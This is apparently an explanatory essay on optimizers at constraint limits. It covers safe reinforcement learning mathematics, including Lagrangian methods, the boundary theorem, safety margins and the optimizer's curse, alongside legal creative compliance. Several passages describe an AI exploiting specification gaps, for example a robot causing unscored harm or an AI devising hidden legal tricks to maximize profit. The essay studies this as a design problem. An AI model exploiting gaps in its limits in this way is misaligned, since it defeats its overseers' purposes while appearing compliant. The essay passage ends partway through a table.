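# Optimizers at the Constraint Boundary and the Problem of Creative Compliance

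## The basic ideas behind constraints, rules and standards

An optimizer is any system, person or organisation that chooses its actions to get more of some quantity, such as a learning program that collects points, a company that seeks profit, or a taxpayer who wants to keep more income. Designers, lenders and lawmakers usually limit the harm that optimizers may do in the process. Computer scientists study such limits in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a numerical score. Scholars of law and society study how taxpayers and companies respond to limits. They use the term creative compliance for a common response, which is to obey the words of a law in a way that defeats its purpose.

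### A robot and a company, each under a limit

Two invented examples resemble cases found in research and in business. In the first, a robot earns a fee for every meal it delivers, and its owner lets it cause at most ten points of damage per shift. In the second, a company wants to grow by borrowing, but its bank has lent to it on condition that its total debt does not exceed £60 million.

The *reward* is the quantity the optimizer tries to maximize. For the company it is profit, and for the robot it is income. In *DeliveryGym*, for example, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models work whole shifts as couriers in simulated cities. They computed earnings as base pay plus tips, minus deductions for late or spoiled food and minus direct expenses such as hospital fees after an accident. A *policy* gives the probability that the optimizer will take each possible action in each situation.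 At a crowded doorway, one policy might wait nine times in ten and push through once. Training changes these probabilities to increase the reward.

The earnings formula contains no charge for running a red light, so a courier who runs one and hits nothing loses no money. In some versions of the training, Kang and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed amount for each red light run and each obstacle hit. This penalty works as a price. If it is two dollars, running a light that saves three dollars' worth of time still leaves the courier a dollar ahead, every time the chance comes up. A *constraint*, by contrast, is a condition that the policy must satisfy while it maximizes reward, however much reward a breach would bring.

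A constraint on harm requires a way to measure harm. This measure is called the *cost function*, and a person can write it or a machine can learn it from examples. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, includes several kinds of cost function. One assigns a fixed cost whenever the agent exceeds a speed limit, so a slight excess has the same cost as a large one. Another assigns a cost that grows as the agent rises further above a permitted height. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), which deals with household robots, gives every object a health score that starts at 100 and reaches zero when the object is wholly damaged. The cost of a clumsy movement is the health it removes. On that scale, the delivery robot's allowance of ten points is a tenth of one object's full health.

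The allowance itself is the *limit*, written d; other writers call it the threshold or the budget. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the whole problem in one line:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, and J_r(π) and J_c(π) are its average total reward and average total cost, with later amounts weighted less than earlier ones. Because the limit applies to the average, a single shift can exceed it. Ignoring the weighting, a robot that does no damage on nine shifts and a hundred points of damage on the tenth averages ten points a shift, so it meets a limit of ten.

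*Slack* is the part of the allowance that a policy leaves unused, d − J_c(π). A robot that averages seven points of damage under a limit of ten has three points of slack. A company that owes £45 million under a limit of £60 million has £15 million of slack.

### Using up a limit and getting around it

Suppose the robot could fit in one more delivery per shift by taking tight corners faster, but would scratch a few more door frames. Training moves it from seven points of damage to ten. The company also finds another profitable project and borrows until it owes £60 million. *Boundary-hugging* means staying at or very near a limit because reward is highest there.

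Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the damage score measures and where the limit is set. If the score counts everything the owner cares about, and the owner will accept ten points of damage in exchange for the deliveries, the robot is doing what the owner wants. A robot that stayed further below the limit would deliver fewer meals for the sake of extra safety that nobody had asked for. An owner who thinks ten points allows too many scratches can lower the limit to eight.

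Now let the robot carry hot soup. Balaji and colleagues built their damage measure to run in two different simulators and defined three kinds of harm: mechanical, thermal and fluid. Heat damage can enter the score only where the simulator tracks temperature, and liquid damage only where it represents liquids, so they supplied those two parts for one simulator, OmniGibson, and not for the other, RoboCasa. A robot that trained on the narrower score could pour soup over a laptop without any charge for the liquid. Even the mechanical part has a floor. It computes damage as

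$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0)$$

where ε is the load on a part of an object, 𝓔 is the load that the part can bear, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that point. Any load below 𝓔 counts as zero. If a thousand light knocks wear a real hinge loose, the score records none of it. Balaji and colleagues present the score as an approximation that ordinary robot simulators can compute, and as an approximation it is a reasonable one. But an approximation leaves room for conduct that does harm and scores well.

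The company has a similar opportunity. Banks base their lending conditions on the figures in a company's accounts. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes how British groups in the 1980s kept debt out of their accounts by placing borrowings in companies that they controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. A group could then owe far more than its lender had meant to allow and still report a figure under the limit.

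A *specification gap* is a difference between the harm that a designer or lawmaker wants to limit and what the written measure counts. It is easy to confuse with boundary-hugging, because in both cases an optimizer satisfies its limit and somebody is unhappy with the result, but the remedies differ. Cutting the robot's allowance from ten points to five will reduce the scratches but do nothing about the soup, which isn't scored. Slack doesn't rule out a specification gap, since a robot may finish its shift with two points of recorded damage, eight points of slack and a ruined laptop. Boundary-hugging and a specification gap can also occur together, as when a company reports exactly £60 million of debt and owes another £20 million through a company that its accounts leave out.

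### Going close to a line in the law

Courts have long accepted that people may use the whole of what the law allows. The best-known statement of this principle is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex rel. Knox* (1930). Superior Oil sold gasoline to shrimp packers in Biloxi, Mississippi, and delivered it at their wharves. The packers carried it on their own boats to Louisiana and passed it on to fishermen, who brought their catch back to Biloxi. Mississippi charged a tax of three and four cents a gallon. The company argued that the Constitution's commerce clause protected the sales from the tax because they were between states, and it produced shipping papers, signed by the boats' masters, naming a destination in Louisiana.

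Holmes accepted that the company's only purpose was to escape the tax, and held that this purpose did not matter. The meaning of a line in the law, he wrote, is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" so long as you do not cross it. If the law punished people for coming within a yard of the line, the true line would be a yard further back, and the same question would come up there.

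Holmes's remark shows why going right up to a legal line can be lawful. The claim that this can also be efficient assumes that whoever drew the line weighed the harm against the benefit and put it in roughly the right place. Holmes did not need that assumption. Where it holds, someone who stops well short of the line gives up something useful, and the public gains little.

Lawyers who quote Holmes's sentence sometimes forget that Superior Oil lost, with two justices dissenting. The gasoline was already in the buyers' hands at Biloxi, to do with as they liked, and the shipping papers served only to make a local sale look interstate. Holmes gave the company's wish to be in interstate commerce as little weight as its wish to avoid tax. The outcome depended on which side of the line the sale was on, and he called that a matter of degree on which minds would differ.

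The freedom to approach a line does not settle where the line runs. Holmes cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916) for his remark. In that case, the owner of some stocks and bonds had placed them with a trustee in another state, but had kept the income for life and a say over where the property went. The Court let Wisconsin tax the whole fund as an inheritance. According to the official summary of the decision, a person on the safe side of a line does no wrong by using the full measure of what the law permits, but an evasion lies on the wrong side "as indicated by the policy, if not by the mere letter". On that view, a law's purpose helps determine where the line is, and an arrangement can cross it while complying with every word of the law.

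### Creative compliance

Creative compliance means arranging one's conduct to fit the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. People who do this can claim to have broken no law, and they escape the effect lawmakers intended.

The term "creative compliance" comes from the socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan. McBarnet places the practice among other responses to a tax bill. People who pay, whether willingly or with complaints, comply with the law. People who invent expenses or hide cash abroad plainly violate it. Creative compliance falls in between, because it has the outward form of obedience but, for the tax authority, much the same result as a violation. Its legality remains only a claim until a court rules on it, but in the meantime that claim protects the taxpayer from the penalties and stigma of fraud.

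In the language of constraints, creative compliance is the deliberate use of a specification gap. McBarnet treats it as partly a matter of attitude. Companies that practice it see the law as material to work on, and they pay lawyers to do the work. A robot can spill soup without any such attitude, because careless carrying was faster and the score did not penalize it, so training made it more likely.

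A thought experiment quoted in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) combines the two cases. Someone gives an AI the world's financial information and all its laws, then the goal of "maximum profit legally". Its author guesses that the AI would produce a stream of new tricks, some of which nobody would notice because they would be beyond human comprehension. Like the robot's instruction, this one sets a reward to maximize and a constraint to satisfy. It doesn't specify whether "legally" refers to the letter of all those laws or to their purposes.

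### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can state a limit as a *rule* or a *standard*. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards from an *adjudicator*. The adjudicator is whoever judges the conduct, whether a court, an agency, a human rater or a model. In Kaplow's example of water pollution, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

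Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as the model of a rule, because only speed determines whether a driver has broken it. A driver can obey the limit at 65 in thick fog and break it at 66 on an empty road at noon. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, so the fog would matter. The delivery robot's ten-point limit is a rule because its owner fixed both the score and the number before the shift began. If the owner instead watched a recording afterwards and decided whether the robot had taken reasonable care, the robot would be working under a standard.

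The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. Kaplow points out that if everyone expects the courts to rely on a particular government study of dangerous substances, a law against releasing "hazardous substances" works almost as if it included the study's list. By the same reasoning, if a robot could reliably predict a rater's verdicts, those verdicts would work almost like a written rule.

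Timing is also separate from detail. A rule can consist of one number or a thousand categories, and an adjudicator applying a standard may look at many circumstances or only a few. Kaplow notes that the rules in a tax code draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked only what tax a person ought to pay.

An "accounting standard" is a published document that tells companies how to prepare their accounts, and it may contain rules, standards in Kaplow's sense, or both. The British accounting standard FRS 5, for example, requires companies to report the substance of their transactions and not merely the legal form. Kaplow would class that requirement as a standard, though accountants and regulators would more often call it a principle. FRS 5 also came with detailed examples, and McBarnet reports that some readers treated those as rules.

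An optimizer can safely stop just short of the line drawn by a clear rule, but under a standard it cannot be sure where the line is. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this uncertainty in *United States v. Wurzbach* (1930), decided on the same day as *Superior Oil*. Prosecutors had charged a congressman with taking money from federal officers and employees for his primary campaign, and one objection was that the statute's phrase "political purpose" was too vague to enforce. Holmes, again writing for the Court, replied that the exact course of a line may be uncertain, but that anyone who thinks will know when he is near it, and that the criminal law commonly makes him take the risk.

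Uncertainty about how a standard will be applied might keep optimizers away from the limit, or it might only burden the honest ones, who would have to guess what an adjudicator will later decide. A precise rule spares them the guessing but gives everyone else a fixed text to work around. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether rules or standards hold up better against a determined optimizer. The answer depends on when an optimizer pursuing reward will go all the way to the limit, and on what goes wrong there if the measurements contain errors or the cost function omits a harm.

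## Why the best policy uses its whole allowance

Suppose the delivery robot has two routes to its customers. The fast route cuts through a crowded hall, earns a reward of 10 per trip and causes 1 point of damage on average. The slow route goes around the hall, earns 6 and causes 0.2 points. The owner has set the limit d at an average of 0.5 points per trip.

If the robot always takes the fast route, it breaks the limit. If it always takes the slow one, it earns 6 and leaves 0.3 points of slack. It can also mix the two, taking the fast route with probability p:

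$$J_r = 6 + 4p, \qquad J_c = 0.2 + 0.8p$$

Reward grows with p, so the best choice is the largest p that the limit allows. Setting 0.2 + 0.8p equal to 0.5 gives p = 0.375. The robot then takes the fast route on three trips in eight, and on average it earns 7.5 and causes exactly 0.5 points of damage per trip.

On those three trips, its average damage is twice the limit. To control single actions as well as the average, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a filter that checks every action just before the agent takes it. The filter compares the action's cost with a threshold that depends on how much budget and time remain.

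### The shadow price

If the owner raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.6, the robot can take the fast route half the time and earn 8. The extra 0.1 points of permitted damage add 0.5 to the reward, a rate of 5 per point. This rate is the *shadow price* of the limit. The term comes from economics, and the university notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain it with a firm that makes several goods under limits. If another £1 million of borrowing would add £50,000 to the profit of the company with the £60 million debt limit, the shadow price is five pence per pound. The company would pay its bank at most five pence for each pound of a small increase in the limit, and it gains roughly the same amount from each pound of debt it can keep out of its accounts.

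To find the shadow price in general, mathematicians fold the limit into the objective. They write the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

where λ, the *multiplier*, is a charge for every unit of cost above the limit and a refund for every unit below it. At the optimum, under mild conditions, a policy π* and a multiplier λ* satisfy the four *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, or KKT conditions, which take their name from three mathematicians. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state them for minimization with any number of limits. For maximizing reward under one limit they become:

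$$J_c(\pi^*) \le d, \qquad \lambda^* \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^*\,(J_c(\pi^*) - d) = 0, \qquad \nabla J_r(\pi^*) = \lambda^* \nabla J_c(\pi^*)$$

The first condition keeps the policy within the limit, and the second rules out a negative λ*. The last means that no small change to the policy adds more reward than λ* times the cost it adds. In the two-route example, a small increase in p adds reward at a rate of 4 and cost at a rate of 0.8, so λ* is 4 / 0.8 = 5, as before.

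The third condition, *complementary slackness*, matters most here. It requires the price multiplied by the slack to equal zero, so at least one of them must be zero. If the price is positive, the policy must use the whole limit, and if the policy leaves any slack, the price must be zero. A company that has borrowed only £45 million of a permitted £60 million would pay nothing to have the limit raised to £70 million.

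Boyd and Vandenberghe's proof takes one line. It needs *strong duality*, which means that the best reward under the limit equals the best value of the Lagrangian when λ is set at λ*. Turned around for maximization, the proof reads

$$J_r(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda^*) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda^*(J_c(\pi^*) - d) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*)$$

The last step holds because π* is within the limit, so the term it drops contributes either zero or a positive amount. The two ends of the chain are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and the product in the middle must be zero. For convex problems, strong duality holds whenever some policy stays strictly below the limit, a requirement called Slater's condition.

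Complementary slackness implies that a limit is fully used whenever its Lagrange multiplier is positive, but it doesn't determine whether the multiplier will be positive in a given problem.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A robot on a real shift makes thousands of choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward and a cost for each state-action pair, a discount factor γ that gives later rewards and costs less weight, and a limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

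Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the usual reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short while getting as much traffic as possible through a system. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Altman showed that the problem becomes simple if one describes a policy by the share of time it spends on each action in each state. These shares make up the policy's *occupancy measure*, ρ. If p_t(s,a) is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t, then

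$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s,a) + \cdots\,\bigr]$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

Total reward is then the sum of each share times the reward for that state and action, divided by 1 − γ. Total cost is calculated the same way. Both are linear in ρ, so if a policy's occupancy measure is halfway between those of two others, its total reward and total cost are the averages of theirs.

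Averaging the action probabilities would not work. Suppose a shortcut has two doors in a row. A bold policy pushes through any door, and a cautious one turns back at any door. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose one policy for the whole trip gets through both doors half the time. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to tossing a new coin at each door, which gets the robot through both only a quarter of the time.

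The coin toss at the start mixes the occupancy measures, and an ordinary policy can reproduce its effect. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves this in general with the formula

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

which gives each action its share of the time spent in that state. At the first door the formula gives even odds. Only the bold policy ever reaches the second door, so there the formula has the robot push through every time. It gets through both doors half the time, just as with the single toss.

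With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents, so any mixture of two is also possible. Maximizing a linear quantity over the polytope under a linear limit is a linear program, so strong duality holds and computers can solve the problem routinely. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the same reasoning to agents that can't observe their full state.

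### The boundary theorem

Fan and colleagues use this geometry to show when an optimal policy must have no slack. They assume finitely many states and actions, and they allow every *stationary* policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the present state. They also assume that at least one policy meets the limit, but that no policy with the highest possible reward does. Every policy that is optimal under the limit then has a cost of exactly d.

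Their proof is by contradiction. The appendix version is the one to follow, because the main text misprints a reward as a cost. Suppose some optimal policy π* has slack, so that J_c(π*) < d. Let π_r be a policy that maximizes reward without the cost limit. By assumption, its cost is above d.

π_r must have a strictly higher reward than π*. If their rewards were equal, π* would have the highest possible reward while also meeting the limit, which the assumptions rule out.

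Now mix the two, giving weight w to the occupancy measure of π_r and weight 1 − w to that of π*. The reward of the mixture is

$$(1-w)\,J_r(\pi^*) + w\,J_r(\pi_r)$$

which is higher than J_r(π*) for any positive w. The cost of the mixture is

$$(1-w)\,J_c(\pi^*) + w\,J_c(\pi_r)$$

which stays at or below d as long as

$$w \le \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r) - J_c(\pi^*)}$$

The numerator of this fraction is the slack, which we assumed is positive, and the denominator is also positive, so some positive w satisfies the inequality. With that w, the mixture stays within the limit and earns more than π*, so π* was not optimal.

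In the two-route example, treat the slow route as π*. Its slack is 0.3 and the costs of the two routes differ by 0.8, so w can be as large as 0.375, which gives the optimal mix. The converse of the theorem is false, since a policy can use its whole allowance without being optimal. If a robot takes the slow route and knocks over enough vases to add 0.3 to its cost, its cost is exactly 0.5, but it still earns only 6.

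### Where the theorem does not apply

A limit may be too loose to matter. As the owner raises d from 0.2 to 1, the best reward rises steadily from 6 to 10. At d = 1 the robot can take the fast route every time, so raising d further doesn't increase the reward. Under a limit of 3, the best policy leaves 2 points of slack and the shadow price is zero. A designer with a simulator can often check for this by training once without the limit. If the resulting policy stays under d, the limit has no effect. In the speed-control tasks of the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the limit did have an effect, because adding it to PPO, a standard learning method, reduced cost by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent.

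The theorem also requires mixed policies to be available. If the owner insists that the robot always take the same route, only the slow one meets a limit of 0.5, and the best permitted policy leaves 0.3 points unused. The loss in reward is larger under a limit of 0.99, where a mixing robot would earn 9.95 and a robot confined to one route would still earn 6. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives sensible reasons for accepting such a loss, since it is hard to explain a random decision or hold anyone accountable for it. At least little randomness is required. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward under K limits never needs to randomize in more than K states, so one state is enough under a single limit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a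 similar bound for discounted rewards.

Most current systems represent their policies with neural networks, whose settings have highly nonlinear effects on reward and cost. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the network can represent a true optimum, but training may not find that optimum. Training proceeds by small steps and can stop at a *local optimum*, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would help. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that learns to avoid obstacles too early, settles on a long detour and never discovers the safe, direct path between them.

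Even so, slack often does point to reward that a policy could still collect. Fan and colleagues prove that if small changes that raise reward also tend to raise cost, a policy can turn a fraction β of its slack into a gain of approximately

$$\beta \times \text{slack} \times \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}$$

where g_r and g_c are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest. The last factor is a local version of the shadow price. For the robot on the slow route it is 5, so spending half of the 0.3 points of slack gains 0.75. Where reward and cost do not rise together, the factor is zero or negative, and spending the slack gains nothing.

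### How training brings a policy to the limit

A learning program has to find the limit by trial and error because it isn't given the optimal mix. What it does near d depends on how its designers built the limit into training.

The most common approach adjusts the multiplier as training goes on. After each batch of experience, the program improves the policy at the current price λ, then updates the price:

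$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

where η is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises when cost is over budget and can fall when the policy is conservative.

The two-route example shows why this process tends to swing back and forth. The fast route is better when the price is below 5, and the slow route is better when it is above 5. Suppose the price starts at zero, η is 0.1, and the robot always switches fully to the better route. It then takes the fast route for the first hundred updates, at twice the permitted cost, while the price climbs to 5 in steps of 0.05. After that the price hovers around 5, rising by 0.05 whenever the robot takes the fast route and falling by 0.03 whenever it takes the slow one. These changes balance when the robot takes the fast route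 37.5 percent of the time, so the average over training settles on the optimal mix, although each individual policy either breaks the limit or leaves slack.

When the multiplier is exactly 5, the two routes score the same, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the limit. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by finding the right multiplier and fixing it there. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* identifies this as a serious flaw in the idea that a correct multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

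Neural-network policies change gradually, which makes the swings smaller but doesn't remove them. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that cost overshot its limit and oscillated in many of their experiments, and they regard both as inherent in the method. The ordinary update responds late because it reacts to the sum of past violations. The paper uses control engineering to add a term that reacts to the present violation and another that reacts to how fast cost is changing. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that control of this kind made strongly unsafe policies rarer during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances that push cost off target and compensating for them.

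Penalties are simpler, but a fixed penalty per unit of cost has the defect just described, because the robot always takes the fast route when the penalty is below 5 and the slow one when it is above 5. Penalizing only the cost above d works better. If that penalty is more than 5 per point, the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the excess, a small excess adds almost no penalty, so the best policy slightly exceeds the limit. With a penalty of κ/2 times the squared excess, the two-route robot exceeds it by 5/κ. *Augmented Lagrangian* methods combine a multiplier with a squared penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this combination to respond immediately while the slower multiplier adjusts.

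Other methods adjust the policy directly, without a learned penalty. PCPO first takes a step that increases reward. If the new policy breaks the limit, PCPO *projects* it, replacing it with the nearest policy that complies. That policy is normally on the limit itself, so projection corrects the violation without adding slack. A related method, CPO, looks for the best small step that satisfies an approximation of the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* found that the constrained quantity stayed more centered on the limit during training with CPO than with a Lagrangian method, where it spread towards both extremes.

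*Barrier methods* come at the limit from inside. They add to the reward a term such as

$$\frac{1}{t}\log(d - J_c)$$

which falls without bound as the slack approaches zero. The number t sets how sharp the barrier is. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that at the resulting optimum the slack times the multiplier equals 1/t, and that the loss of reward is at most 1/t for a single limit. The two-route robot therefore keeps a slack of 1/(5t). With t = 10 that is 0.02 points, and the robot earns 7.4 in place of 7.5. With t = 100 the slack shrinks to 0.002. A barrier thus leaves a small margin, though for a given t the margin is narrowest where the shadow price is highest, which is also where the robot has most to gain from going over.

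These guarantees assume that the program can calculate exactly how much of the allowance its policy uses. In practice it estimates this from samples, so even a barrier method can exceed the limit.

Fan and colleagues designed an update that moves the policy's cost toward the limit d from either side. One part raises reward while holding cost steady. The other lowers cost when the policy is over d and raises it when the policy is under. They point out that an ordinary multiplier can fall only to zero, after which slack has no further effect on training, whereas their second term keeps raising cost until the slack is gone.

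That design makes sense only if the best policy lies on the limit, but the convergence proof doesn't assume this. Under the proof's conditions, the cost converges to the limit d whether or not the best policy lies there, and the proof guarantees a nonnegative multiplier only if the end point is also a local optimum. If the multiplier there is negative, the robot could get more reward by doing less damage, but the update would still hold it at the limit.

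### Closeness to the limit as a score

Researchers who compare these methods often count unused allowance as a fault. Xu and colleagues loosen the limit early in training to keep the policy from becoming too cautious, then tighten it again. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) alternates between raising reward under the current budget and lowering cost without giving up reward. If the policy's cost settles far below the intended budget, the algorithm enlarges the budget to make the policy less conservative.

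Fan and colleagues quantify this attitude with "boundary proximity", |Ĉ − d|, the distance between a policy's measured cost and the limit, and they treat smaller values as better. In their one test, a simulated task where a simple robot steers past hazards towards goals, their method earned more reward than two other methods. It also kept its cost near the limit, while the others settled well below it. They caution that one task doesn't establish a general ranking and that boundary proximity is not a substitute for reward.

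Because the measure takes an absolute value, a policy 2 points over the limit gets the same score as one 2 points under. Ma and colleagues had already run into the consequences. In four navigation tasks with a budget of 25, they judged a solution better the higher its reward and the closer its cost to the budget. They printed the closest cost in bold. Their results for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals were:

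| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Distance from the budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' method | 26.50 | 26.90 | 1.90 over |
| IPO, a barrier method | 25.52 | 27.51 | 2.51 over |
| CPO | 19.79 | 27.69 | 2.69 over |
| PPO-Lagrangian, with a learned multiplier | 20.68 | 21.02 | 3.98 under |
| CRPO, which alternates reward steps and cost steps | 22.61 | 30.41 | 5.41 over |

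The bold figure was 26.90. Only the PPO-Lagrangian policy was within the budget on average, and it ranked fourth out of five by the closeness criterion. Its cost varied a good deal between runs, with a spread of 4.50, so some of its runs may also have gone over. For a four-legged walking robot in the same paper, Ma and colleagues instead ranked methods by reward among those that met all the limits. Every method met them with room to spare, so the winner was the one with the highest reward.

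The second test is better even when the limit is exactly right. Suppose the cost function counts all the harm and the owner has chosen d with care. Slack may then mean lost reward, which makes it a useful warning sign for an engineer, but the reward figure already records that loss. If two policies both meet the limit, the one that earns more is better for the owner, however close each is to the limit. If they earn the same, most owners would prefer the one that does less harm, while a score for closeness would favor the one that does more.

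Trained policies are rarely true optima, so one can easily earn more reward than another at lower cost. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a method that earned higher reward at lower cost than its competitors across 16 navigation tasks, all with a budget of 25. The paper also gives a rough test of how much reward a larger allowance adds, using an existing method, PPOSaute, trained with budgets of 25 and 5. In a task with a simulated four-legged "ant", the smaller budget cut average cost from 17.5 to 3.9, while reward went from 2,711 to 2,704, a difference well within the variation between runs. For a running "cheetah", cost fell from 17.1 to 3.7 and reward by less than 2 percent. In those two tasks, most of the allowance added almost no reward, so an owner who looked at the shadow price would have good reason to lower the limit. A lower limit does not always work, since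 PPOSaute exceeded the smaller budget in every navigation task.

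## Errors at the limit and the use of safety margins

The boundary theorem places the best policy exactly on the limit, and it assumes the designer knows the true value of the limited quantity for each policy. In practice the designer has only an estimate. Suppose the delivery robot's owner now limits damage to 100 points a month and raises the robot's speed until the estimated damage is exactly 100. The damage score counts the right things, but the estimate may be off by a few points either way. If it is as likely to be too low as too high, about half the robots tuned this way will exceed the limit. A more accurate estimate would make the excesses smaller but wouldn't change that fraction.

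The usual remedy is a *margin*: the owner imposes a limit somewhat below the real one. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the imposed limit should be

$$d - z\sigma$$

where z depends on how often the owner will tolerate a violation. For 5 percent z is 1.645, so with σ = 5 the margin is 8.2 points and the robot must stay at an estimated 91.8. Bringing violations down to 1 percent takes a margin of 11.6. These figures depend on the shape of the distribution. If the owner knows only the standard deviation, a general bound called Cantelli's inequality guarantees the 5 percent figure with a margin of 21.8.

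### Selection favors low estimates

Those margins suit an owner who tunes a single robot, but an optimizer compares many policies. Suppose ten versions of the robot all cause the same true damage, and the owner's estimates of it are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The owner will pick the version with the lowest estimate, which is on average 7.7 points below the true damage.

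Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the recommended option's true value falls short of its estimate, even though no estimate is biased. With equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected shortfall is 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

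The short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) carries over to costs with the signs reversed. Let a be the version with the lowest estimated cost Ĉ, and b the version with the lowest true cost C. The true cost of a is at least that of b, and its estimated cost is at most that of b, so

$$C_a - \hat{C}_a \;\ge\; C_b - \hat{C}_b$$

The errors don't affect which version is b, so the right side averages zero. The left side, the amount by which the owner underestimates the chosen version, therefore averages at least zero.

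Choosing among several versions can remove most of the protection a margin provides. Suppose all ten versions truly cost slightly over 100, and the owner accepts any that scores below 91.8. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the owner needs a margin of 12.8.

The effect is weaker when the options really differ. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, a figure Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22. Errors shared by all the options also weaken the effect. If a worn sensor reads five points low for every version, choosing among the versions adds no further bias, but each reading is still five points too low.

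Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose robots of one kind cause 110 points of damage on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and one scores 98 on a test whose error also has a standard deviation of 5. The best guess for that robot is 104, halfway between the two figures. Ranking options by these adjusted estimates removes the bias. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities, which is hard for a new kind of robot.

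A learning program makes this kind of choice thousands of times. Many programs use a *critic*, a network that predicts the future cost of each action, and steer the policy towards actions with low predicted costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes, for CPO and a Lagrangian method with PID control. The predictions were consistently too low. Errors also spread from state to state, because a critic learns the cost of one state partly from its own prediction for the next.

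*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same bias and replaces the prediction with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that falls as the critic becomes more certain. Gao and colleagues instead penalize states that resemble ones where the agent previously incurred costs. Violations fell, and reward stayed comparable to that of other methods. This result fits their view that low predictions cause violations but doesn't prove it, because the penalty acts as a safety margin and would reduce violations even if the critic had been accurate.

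### Four meanings of "within the limit"

Even when a designer knows a policy's average cost perfectly, the cost still varies from one episode to the next. Consider a policy that costs nothing in 99 percent of episodes and 2,500 in the rest. Its mean cost is 25. Whether it complies with a limit of 25 depends on what the limit applies to:

| Meaning | Requirement on the episode cost C | Does the policy comply? |
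|---|---|---|
| In expectation | The mean of C is at most 25 | Yes, with no slack |
| With high probability (a *chance constraint*) | C is at most 25 in at least 95% of episodes | Yes, in 99% |
| In the average of the worst cases (*conditional value at risk*, or CVaR) | The mean of C over the worst 10% of episodes is at most 25 | No, that mean is 250 |
| With certainty (an *almost-sure constraint*) | C is at most 25 with probability one | No |

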